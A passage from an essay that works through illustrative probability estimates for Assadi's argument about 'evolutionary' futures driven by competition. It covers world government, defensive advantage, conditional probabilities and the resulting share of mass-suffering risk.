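These figures are only illustrations. The result is a lower bound because a world government might form and still fail to control competition. It also assumes that civilization survives, and a 20% chance that extinction comes first would lower it to about 17%. Assadi's main point is that a very low estimate requires a lot of confidence. If all three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.21 or less to bring the result below 1%, which means being nearly 80% sure at every step that the safeguard would exist.

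The second and third figures must be conditional on the earlier failures. Suppose a strong defensive advantage has a 50% chance of existing, and the chance that a world government forms is 20% if it exists and 40% if it doesn't, because conquest is easier without it. The chance of no world government is still 0.7, but the chance of no defensive advantage, given no world government, is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If coordination is equally likely to fail either way, the bound drops from 21% to 18%.

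The bound also assumes that if all three conditions are missing, competition leads to a future almost no one would have chosen. Millidge's argument that competition can produce kindness gives some reason to doubt this. The figure should be lower for anyone who thinks unchecked competition might produce a future people would have chosen anyway.

Even a correct figure of 21% would not be the probability of mass suffering. Assadi defines an evolutionary future by how it comes about, not by how good or bad it is, so it could be pleasant, miserable or empty. A future that people chose could also be terrible for minds that had no say in the choice. Suppose that mass suffering occurs in 10% of evolutionary futures and 2% of all others. If the chance of an evolutionary future is exactly 21%, the total risk is

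0.21 × 0.10 + 0.79 × 0.02 ≈ 0.037

or about 3.7%. More than two-fifths of that risk comes from futures in which people escaped the evolutionary outcome.
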